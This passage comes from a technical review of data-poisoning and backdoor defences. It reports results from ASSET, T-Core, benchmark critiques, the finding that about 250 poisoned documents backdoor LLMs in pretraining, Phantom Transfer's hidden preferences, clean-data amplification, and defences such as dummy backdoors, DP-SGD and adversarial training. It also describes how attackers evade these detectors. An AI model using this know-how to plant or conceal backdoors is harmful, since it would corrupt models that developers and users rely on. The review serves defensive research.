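An attacker who knows the details of the detector can weaken it too. Pan and colleagues added small changes to the poison to lower its loss under a trained copy of the detector. ASSET then found 60.6% of BadNets poison, and the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time after filtering. Using the flagged images for unlearning reduced the attack's success rate to 3.21% but lowered accuracy by about five points. When the attacker had to guess the detector's architecture, ASSET found 99.7% of the poison.

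### When the defender can train only the head

In the last-layer tests, the developer trained only the last layer of the classifier, but ASSET still trained a separate, entire network as a detector. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) considered a defender who lacks the resources to train an entire network.

One experiment used a frozen encoder pretrained on STL-10 and a three-layer head trained on CIFAR-10 data with 1,250 poisoned images, which made up 20% of the target class. Confusion training and ASSET received 1,000 clean images. A new head was then trained on the data that remained after each detector's filtering.

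| Detector | BadNets poison found (%) | Attack success afterwards (%) | Blended poison found (%) | Attack success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 92.2 | — | 89.1 |
| Strip | 6.1 | 87.2 | 6.0 | 83.0 |
| Activation clustering | 71.9 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 39.2 |
| Spectre | 22.2 | 74.8 | 29.4 | 68.6 |
| Confusion training | 0.0 | 92.2 | 0.0 | 89.1 |
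| ASSET | 32.2 | 64.7 | 22.9 | 87.1 |

ASSET found 22.9% of the Blended poison in this test, compared with 99.2% in the earlier last-layer test. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because this test used a different encoder and much less poison. But no detector came close to making the model safe. Spectral signatures found more Blended poison than the others partly because it flagged many images, including about 37% of the clean ones.

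### Why the gap in loss closes

Confusion training and ASSET both need the network to treat clean and poisoned images differently, and a frozen encoder leaves little room for that. Take a head with a single layer, which multiplies the features $g(x)$ by a matrix $W$. For any two images,

$$\|W g(x_1) - W g(x_2)\| \le \|W\| \, \|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. If the encoder gives a clean bird and a poisoned truck similar features, the head can separate them only by using very large weights. A defender who can train the whole network could change $g$ to move the two apart.

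The trigger must still affect the features somehow, or the attack wouldn't succeed 92% of the time. It is hard to make the head forget ordinary birds and trucks without also changing how it responds to the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues applied confusion training to the head alone, the 40% of images with the lowest loss included many clean ones.

Learning speed also stopped being a useful signal of poison. When trained from scratch, the network learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones, as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* assumes. With a clean, frozen encoder, the head learned BadNets poison at about the same pace as clean images, and Blended poison more slowly. This is plausible because the encoder has already learned many of the visual patterns that distinguish the classes, and the head only has to use them.

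The defence from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* therefore removed the wrong data. On a traffic-sign dataset poisoned with BadNets, it isolated 392 images, none of them poisoned. Unlearning them cut accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%, and the attack still succeeded 64.9% of the time. Even when the defence isolated 1,960 images, none were poisoned. If the encoder already contained a backdoor with the same trigger, the head did learn the poison faster, but only in the first few epochs.

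Head-only training might weaken Memorization Discrepancy too. The earlier checkpoint and the current model would share an encoder, so an attacker's alteration would change the features identically in both. Only the heads could respond differently, so poison made for the current model would be more likely to also fool the checkpoint.

### Starting from clean examples instead

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for data they can trust, because the signs of poison change with the attack and the training method. Their defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping or T-Core, starts with no trusted set and builds one from the poisoned data:

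1. The developer trains a head on the whole dataset and records how the images of each class are arranged in several layers of the network. T-Core keeps only images that belong to the largest cluster in every layer. Of these, it selects the ones that have the most consistent neighbours from one layer to the next, up to 1% of the class.
2. These seed images serve as the trusted set for confusion training. T-Core adds the images with the *highest* loss to the trusted set, and repeats the process until the set contains at least a tenth of the data.
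3. T-Core damages the encoder's performance by changing its normalisation settings, then uses the trusted set to learn which channels help the most to restore it. It resets the 10% of channels that help least, in case they contain a backdoor.
4. The developer trains the head and the reset channels on the trusted set. T-Core gradually adds images with a low loss, first from each class and then from the whole dataset.
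5. For the remaining images, T-Core trains a temporary copy of the model on them for one epoch. It adds those whose loss falls least, and stops when the trusted set contains 90% of the dataset.

In step 2, T-Core uses the same confusion training that failed as a detector. Low losses no longer identified poisoned images, but the images with the highest losses were almost all clean. A defender who needs only some clean data can use those images and ignore the rest, where clean and poisoned images are mixed.

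Step 5 again assumes that the model learns poisoned images faster than difficult clean ones. But most of the dataset is already in the trusted set by then, so the defence relies on this assumption much less than *Anti-Backdoor Learning* does.

In 212 of 225 tests, covering five datasets and various attacks and poisoning rates, the first step yielded no poisoned seed images. On CIFAR-10, the complete T-Core method reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 89.12% to 5.90%. Accuracy rose from 84.84% to 87.35%, but T-Core also retrains up to 10% of the encoder's channels, which the detectors in the table could not do. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of T-Core's accuracy gains to this extra training.

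T-Core can also deal with a poisoned encoder, though sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. In one test, it reduced the attack's success rate from 98.51% to 4.29%, but accuracy on STL-10 fell from 76.58% to 55.23%. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so setting some aside does more harm than it would in a larger dataset.

The defence is sensitive to when the trusted set stops growing. When the set reached 90% of CIFAR-10, it contained 13 images poisoned by the Blended attack. At 95% it contained 88, and the attack succeeded 79.38% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't directly see that growing the set from 90% to 95% was too much.

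Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how T-Core chose its seeds and had access to the encoder and the dataset. The attacker designed a trigger that made poisoned images resemble the seeds in several layers. The attack succeeded 13.42% of the time when the trigger could shift each colour value by up to 8, and 21.49% of the time when the limit was 12. When the limit was 16, T-Core chose 38 poisoned images as seeds, and the attack succeeded 92.52% of the time. The method therefore resists an informed attacker only if the attacker is limited to small changes.

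### Did the defence work, or did the attack fail?

Attacks depend on the training method too. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) recreated the original tests of four attacks, then changed one part of the training at a time.

One of them, feature collision, makes a poisoned image by solving

$$\min_x \; \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 + \beta \|x - x_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

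The first term gives the poison almost the same features as the target, the picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the poison looking like an ordinary picture of another class. A head trained to give the poison its label will then tend to give the target the same label. This works well if the victim uses the attacker's encoder $g$, but a different encoder may give the two pictures very different features.

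In the recreated tests, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, but this fell to 4% when Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the victim's old-fashioned network with a ResNet-18. Convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, initially succeeded 88% of the time. With normalised inputs and random crops and flips, its success rate was 37% when the victim's network was trained with the optimiser Adam and 12% (19% in the main text) with stochastic gradient descent, the more common choice for image networks. Feature collision did slightly better with stochastic gradient descent (51%) than with Adam (42%), so neither optimiser is safer against both attacks.

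They then built a common benchmark in which the attacker poisons 1% of the data and can shift each colour value by at most 8. For transfer learning, the victim takes an encoder pretrained on a different dataset and trains only a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. For training from scratch, the victim uses all 50,000 images.

| Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Transfer, attacker knows the encoder | Transfer, attacker doesn't know it | From scratch |
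|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | — | — | 26.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Bullseye Polytope is the strongest attack in the first column and almost harmless in the last. This fits EPIC's finding that far fewer poisons are effective when the whole network is trained. But on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of the from-scratch trials, although Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25. The success of gradient matching also depended on the victim model's architecture. When the victim was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against the architecture the attacker had used and 8% of the time against a VGG-11.

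The same poisoning rate can have different effects depending on the size of the training set. When the training set in the recreated tests grew from 500 images to 50,000, with the poisoning rate still at 1%, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence for a defence if the attack rarely works without it. Bullseye Polytope succeeds only about 2% of the time in the last column, so even a useless defence tested there would appear to work. Some of the T-Core results have this problem. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, WaNet succeeded 3.33% of the time without a defence and 0.94% with T-Core, so that test reveals little about T-Core. Its results against Blended on CIFAR-10 are much more informative, because the undefended attack nearly always worked.

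The same caution applies when attackers try to evade a defence. Pan and colleagues altered WaNet poison to get past ASSET, and the alterations reduced the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 41.2% even with no defence in place. Applying ASSET brought the rate down to 11.4%, so much of the total fall came from the alterations.

### How widely do researchers test defences?

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. A third of the defences work during training, and nearly 60% examine or repair a finished model.

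Over 73% of the papers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most papers tested one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and clean-label attacks were rare. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most papers also did not report how the defence affects a model trained on unpoisoned data, which matters for methods that always remove or unlearn some data.

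By the review's own count, about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence, although its introduction states that researchers almost never test one. The quality of these tests may be the more serious problem, since a defence can look robust if the attacker tries only one weak way of evading it.

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves against five attacks, using four types of network and three datasets. On ImageNet, only META-SIFT, the automatic method for finding clean images, kept attack success at 1% or lower with useful accuracy, roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either failed to stop the attacks or left the model too inaccurate to be useful. But META-SIFT wasn't reliably better, since it stopped Narcissus on CIFAR-100 only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

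Changing the network could matter as much as changing the data. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the attacks' average success rate to about 7% with a DenseNet, a convolutional network like the ResNet. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the average was still about 51%.

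## What happens when a language model sees each example only once?

Most of the image networks discussed so far trained on every picture dozens of times, so a defender could follow a picture's loss from one epoch to the next. Developers of large language models usually can't do this. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from so much text that it trains on most documents about once.

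In pretraining, the developer collects and shuffles the text beforehand, as with any fixed dataset, but each document is new to the model when it comes up, as on a stream. The poison could be anywhere in the text, so the developer has no clean burn-in phase. There is also no second epoch, so Anti-Backdoor Learning, which takes 20 epochs to separate images by their loss, would get only one loss value per document.

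### How long does a model remember a document?

A developer who saves checkpoints can run them on a document later and reconstruct its loss history. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, did this to help auditors check what a developer says about its training data. They measured how much better a checkpoint predicts a document than it predicts held-out text:

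$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

Here $d$ is the document, $W$ is the checkpoint, and $D_v$ is a set of documents the model never trains on. If the documents in $D_v$ have an average loss of 3.2 and $d$ has a loss of 3.0, $M$ is 0.2.

In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, for just under one epoch and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, $M$ was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a piece of data, and then gradually fell. The pattern disappeared when they grouped the documents in a different order from the training order.

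They found the same short-lived memory in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The memory was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. Near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, it became faint in the smaller model but remained clear in the larger one.

This makes it harder to compare checkpoints. If one checkpoint comes from before the model trained on a document and the other from just after, the model's predictions will have changed whether or not the document is poisoned, so a high score might only mean that the document was recent. If both checkpoints come from much later, the comparison misses the jump. Using two checkpoints from before the model trained on the document would be safer, as Memorization Discrepancy does on a stream.

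Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't find inserted backdoors, because it doesn't detect small additions to the data.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of pretraining poisoning depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

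They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half included only the two smallest sizes and trained on half or double that amount. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

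The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Clean documents also lack the trigger, so adding more of them probably does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

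They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on datasets whose clean part ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate the same when $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, $\beta$ has to increase by

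$$\frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000 / \ln 1{,}000)}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx 3.4$$

Poisoning a dataset 100 times as large takes only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

Filtering is seriously difficult when so few documents are poisoned. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were the same length, the largest model would have trained on about 155 million of them, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would discard about 1.5 million of them to remove 250 poisoned ones. Checking a sample wouldn't help much either. Choi and colleagues could test a developer's claims with 1% of the data, but a sample that size would contain only two or three of the poisoned documents.

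A defence that compares checkpoints could, however, benefit from the small number of poisoned documents. A checkpoint from a fifth of the way through the run would have trained on about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, half the number that failed to create a backdoor in a full run, so it probably wouldn't have learned the backdoor yet. But the model learns so much in the rest of pretraining that many clean documents would probably have high scores too. Scoring every document with one old checkpoint would also add about a third to the compute needed for pretraining, if running a model on a text takes a third as much compute as training on it, as Choi and colleagues assume.

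An attacker would have to publish more documents than end up in the training data, because some don't survive crawling, text extraction and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much of the content injected into web pages survives these steps.

### Order and later training

To study the effects of order with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the number of poisoned batches and the share of poison in each. The total number of poisoned examples again mattered most, though the attack needed more of them when they were packed into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In realistic pretraining,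 the poison would be so sparse that few batches would contain more than one poisoned document.

The amount of earlier clean training made little difference to how quickly the model learned the backdoor. Checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 batches, all given the same low learning rate, had learned it after four fully poisoned batches. A long clean history gives the defender a reference checkpoint, but it doesn't make the model resistant to poison.

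Training on clean data after the attack weakened the backdoor slowly. In one run, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop of the same size took more steps than the last. The speed also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but three cases were too few to explain why. A model may quickly forget a single document but retain behaviour it learned from many.

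Order mattered more in fine-tuning. Poison was most effective when spread throughout the data. When it all came at the beginning, later clean data could reduce the attack success rate to almost zero. Poison at the end could work well with a constant learning rate but was ineffective when the rate fell towards zero. This fits Wang and Chaudhuri's finding, for linear classifiers on streams, that the best positions for poison depend on the learning rate.

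After pretraining, developers also train a model to behave well, and this might remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But the fine-tuning examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted, which a real defender might not know. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from pretraining could survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with a strength that varied widely by type of backdoor and rose with model size.

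### When the percentage matters

The near-constant number applies to particular backdoors, not to every kind of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a general loss of quality instead. They compared poisoned and clean models by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase on clean text was approximately

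$$\Delta \approx C \varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and over the course of training. Under this law, an attacker who wants to damage a model in general needs more poison as the dataset grows, because a fixed number of documents becomes an ever smaller fraction.

The percentage of poisoned examples also matters for a fine-tuning poison that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Phantom Transfer*. The poisoned examples look harmless, but they give the model a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

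Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data before training, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model looked for suspicious examples using a full description of the attack, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any of four targets. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. With this defence, how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's favourite fell from 78% to 24% for one target but rose from 36% to 52% for another.

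"Survived 11 defences" slightly overstates the result. One of the 11 was a control that removed a random 10% of the data, and a classifier trained on known poison stopped the attack for one of the four targets. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned, so removing some of them couldn't lower the percentage of poisoned data. But a backdoor version of the attack used a dataset that was half clean, and it still survived both the fully informed filter and paraphrasing.

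None of the 11 defences used the model's responses during training, so the results don't show whether losses or gradients would reveal this poison. Four of the defences searched for unusual examples using features from a separate model. Overall, the results show that a defender can't rely on inspecting the data.

### Can clean data make poison stronger?

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made poison more effective, although clean data would normally be expected to dilute it or make no difference. The poison was meant to make a model answer in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. A model fine-tuned only on 5,000 poisoned examples never did this. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned examples alone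 for the same number of steps had no effect.

The effect depends on three conditions:

- **A distinguishing trigger:** The poisoned examples must have a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the German experiment, the effect disappeared.
- **Similar clean data:** The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones in task and format. General instruction data had a weaker effect or none.
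- **Enough poison:** Below a minimum number of poisoned examples, clean data doesn't help the attacker.

A small image classifier behaved the same way. Its poisoned training images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a patch and were labelled 7. At first, the patch made the model call other digits a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%, but adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

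Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. It tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that this is wrong, which leaves the trigger. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

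where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, whereas unrelated examples leave it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed 0.06, however much clean data the developer adds.

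This is a problem for a defender who tests a suspicious subset by training a model on it, because the subset might seem harmless alone but still create a backdoor as part of the full dataset. The finding doesn't contradict the evidence that clean training after an attack can weaken a backdoor, because here the model learns from clean and poisoned data together.

The effect may not matter in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues didn't test. In their experiments, clean data began to weaken the poison again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments were probably at least that sparse. Clarke and colleagues also used small language models, and nearly all their tests updated only a small set of added parameters.

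### Defences that don't need a loss history

Some newer defences for language models avoid the single-pass problem because they don't need to follow each example over many epochs. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that this also disables any backdoor the attacker has planted.

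The method relies on different backdoors using similar mechanisms inside the model. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's internal activations at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, and the average is over a set of prompts $D$. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, it was usually 0.6 to 0.8.

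In the training-time version, the defender mixes the dummy examples into the fine-tuning data and removes the dummy backdoor afterwards. Across three models and three types of trigger, this reduced the success rate of the unknown backdoor from 52–90% to 0–3%. The defender can also apply the method to a finished model. The next table compares this version with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of refusals, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

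| Attack success (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string as trigger | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The comparison suggests that the dummy backdoor does more than teach the model to refuse. The defence's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an attacker's backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the defence, and each result comes from a single run with 99 test prompts.

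Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, search for the poisoned examples themselves, in models fine-tuned to summarise documents. They estimate how much a training example $i$ affects the model's loss on a clean example $t$:

$$I(i, t) = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla\mathcal{L}(i)$$

This is close to the inner product of gradients in accumulative poisoning, except that $H$ adjusts it for the curvature of the loss. The calculation uses only the model after fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't need earlier checkpoints. The method averages the influence over 1,000 clean documents and checks the most influential examples for signs such as a negative summary of a positive text. It then makes the model unlearn the suspicious ones.

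Between 85% and 92% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, but this doesn't show how much poison it missed. Unlearning restored 85.3% of the model's normal behaviour on average. Against attackers who tried to evade the defence, for instance by using less influential poison, it restored 78% to 82%. The method still needs clean documents for comparison. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender who has none could use the least influential training examples, but this assumes that poison is always influential.

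### Learning from users

The stream setting applies again when a developer keeps updating a language model on conversations with users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a documented example. The developer has a trusted checkpoint from before the conversations began, and an attacker can talk to the current model and adapt their next messages based on its replies.

Memorization Discrepancy suits this situation better than it suits pretraining, but it would need changes. An attacker who can only chat with the model doesn't see its parameters, so the poison may not be tailored closely enough to the current model to stand out. Also, an image classifier makes one prediction per picture, whereas a language model makes one for every token. Suppose that 20 tokens in a conversation of 1,000 have a discrepancy of 3 and the rest have 0.1. The average is only 0.16, which could easily be normal for a clean conversation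 on an unfamiliar subject. The defender would probably have to look for short passages with high scores instead of averaging over the whole text.

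## Do clipping, adversarial training and certified guarantees carry over?

Most of the defences discussed so far work only if poison differs from clean data in a way the defender can measure, and that difference changes with the attack and the training method. Other defences limit how much any one example, poisoned or clean, can affect the model. They need no clean checkpoint or detection threshold, so they should transfer more easily between fixed datasets and streams.

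### Clipping with added noise

Gradient clipping worked fairly well against accumulative poisoning on a stream. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, clips the gradient of each example separately and adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\beta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma C\,\xi\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the maximum gradient length allowed, $\xi$ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Developers normally use DP-SGD to stop a model from revealing private training data. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions, so they tested DP-SGD against poisoning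 in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*.

They first trained a linear classifier from scratch to tell pictures of coats from pictures of dresses. An attacker added randomly mislabelled pictures, up to 40% of the number of clean ones. This lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its original value without a defence and by 1.1% with clipping. Adding noise as well made the result worse.

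Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had designed to lower overall accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.8% without a defence and by 21.7% with a tight clipping limit. The poison included 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat, and the model fitted these first, then adjusted to the clean data. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic. That is fair, because a developer who looked for duplicates would find the copies.

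The targeted poisoning experiments used feature collision attacks on models that were trained on clean data and then retrained with the poison included. This is closer to a stream after a burn-in phase than to training from scratch. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping reduced the success rate of a single poisoned example from 46.6% to 9.3%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. A setting with noise achieved the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

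An attacker can get around clipping by using several poisoned examples whose gradients point the same way, because the clipped gradients still add up. On the shopping records, this attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, though the average number of poisoned examples it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

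Backdoors are harder still for DP-SGD. When Hong and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with a patch, the poisoned gradients started out much larger than the clean ones, but the gap closed as the network learned the patch, leaving little for clipping to remove. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested DP-SGD against seven backdoor attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD reduced the average attack success rate only from 97.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 70.7%. It stopped one attack almost completely but left four with success rates above 99%.

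DP-SGD can run on either a fixed dataset or a data stream because it treats each batch separately, but its protection depends on the attacker's objective and on how many poisoned examples they can add.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the learner trains on the worst version of each image within a set distance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

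Researchers developed it to protect finished models from tampered inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that it also limits the damage from delusive poison. Suppose an attacker changes a picture $x$ into $\hat{x}$, moving it by at most $\epsilon$. The original is then also within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned version, so the worst loss around $\hat{x}$ must be at least as high as the loss on $x$:

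$$\mathcal{L}(x, y;\, \theta) \le \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}+\delta, y;\, \theta)$$

Averaging over the data bounds the ordinary risk, which is the expected loss on clean data. A model that does well on the worst versions of the poisoned pictures must also do well on the originals, even though the defender never sees the originals. The bound holds however the attacker chose the changes, even if they altered every picture.

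Tao and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255 for both attacker and defender. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training images | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| Each altered to resemble another class | 15.7 | 84.2 |
| Each altered to make its own class more obvious | 61.4 | 86.7 |
| One pattern per class, suggesting another class | 9.4 | 86.4 |
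| One random pattern per class | 10.1 | 84.6 |

Adversarial training restored most of the lost accuracy in every case. But a developer whose data were clean all along would lose over nine points of accuracy by using it (first row). The best variant tested reduced this loss to about seven points. Random noise of the same size recovered little accuracy against most of the poisons, so the direction of the changes matters.

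Tao and colleagues exclude data that arrive in sequence, where an attacker could exploit the order. The inequality is true for any model, but it helps only if the model has reached a low adversarial loss. On a stream, the learner may take just one step on each batch, and accumulative poisoning makes a single step harmful. Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training on streams, but their version changed the pixels to lower the loss instead of raising it, so their results don't settle the question either.

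### What if the attacker wants something else?

The bound covers ordinary accuracy when the attacker makes small changes and leaves the labels correct. Attackers can succeed by aiming at something else.

An attacker can instead make the model easy to fool after training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works with faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose such a pattern has an average strength of 0.01 in the correct direction, and $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed, is 0.02. On clean data, the worst change turns 0.01 into −0.01, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore the pattern. If the attacker first strengthens the pattern to 0.03 in the training data, the worst change leaves it at 0.01, and the model learns to rely on it. In test images the pattern's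 strength is still only 0.01, so someone who tampers with them can reverse it.

In this example, the defender could train with a limit of 0.03. A limit of $2\epsilon$ is enough for any attack of this kind, because an original picture that someone later changes by $\epsilon$ is at most $2\epsilon$ from its poisoned version. In experiments, limits of $1.5\epsilon$ to $1.75\epsilon$ worked best.

Adversarial training may not protect even ordinary accuracy. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes an attack called EntF, which makes classes harder to tell apart by moving each image's features away from its own class or towards a neighbouring one. The attack challenged the belief that poison can do little harm to adversarial training if the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a low ordinary loss only if the adversarial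 loss is low. An attacker who mixes the classes together can keep the adversarial loss high.

The theorem does not cover backdoor patches, because they change a few pixels by a large amount. When Gao and colleagues used adversarial training against BadNets, a limit of $\epsilon = 12/255$ reduced accuracy to about 80%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Up to that limit, a larger $\epsilon$ made the backdoor stronger. The attack failed only at 16/255, where accuracy was around 70%.

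Training on images with pixels shifted to new positions worked much better. The shifts distort a patch, and this training stopped BadNets almost completely, with about 85% accuracy. It didn't work well against Blend's faint overlay, but training with small colour changes could stop that. Training with both kinds of change reduced the average success rate of the seven backdoors to 2.4%, with an accuracy of 81.6%, about 13 points below an undefended model.

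*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also found that adversarial training could make models robust to backdoors. In its experiments, the adversarial loss (the share of training examples on which a small change could fool the model) rose from 9% to 41% as the attacker added more poison. A developer might therefore be able to use a high adversarial loss as a warning that a dataset contains many backdoored examples, without having to identify them.

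### Training against the poison itself

Ordinary adversarial training prepares the model for images with a high loss, but targeted poison works by moving the model towards a mistake on a different image. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore had the defender make poison during training. For each batch:

1. The defender splits the images at random into a poison group and a target group, and picks a false label for the targets.
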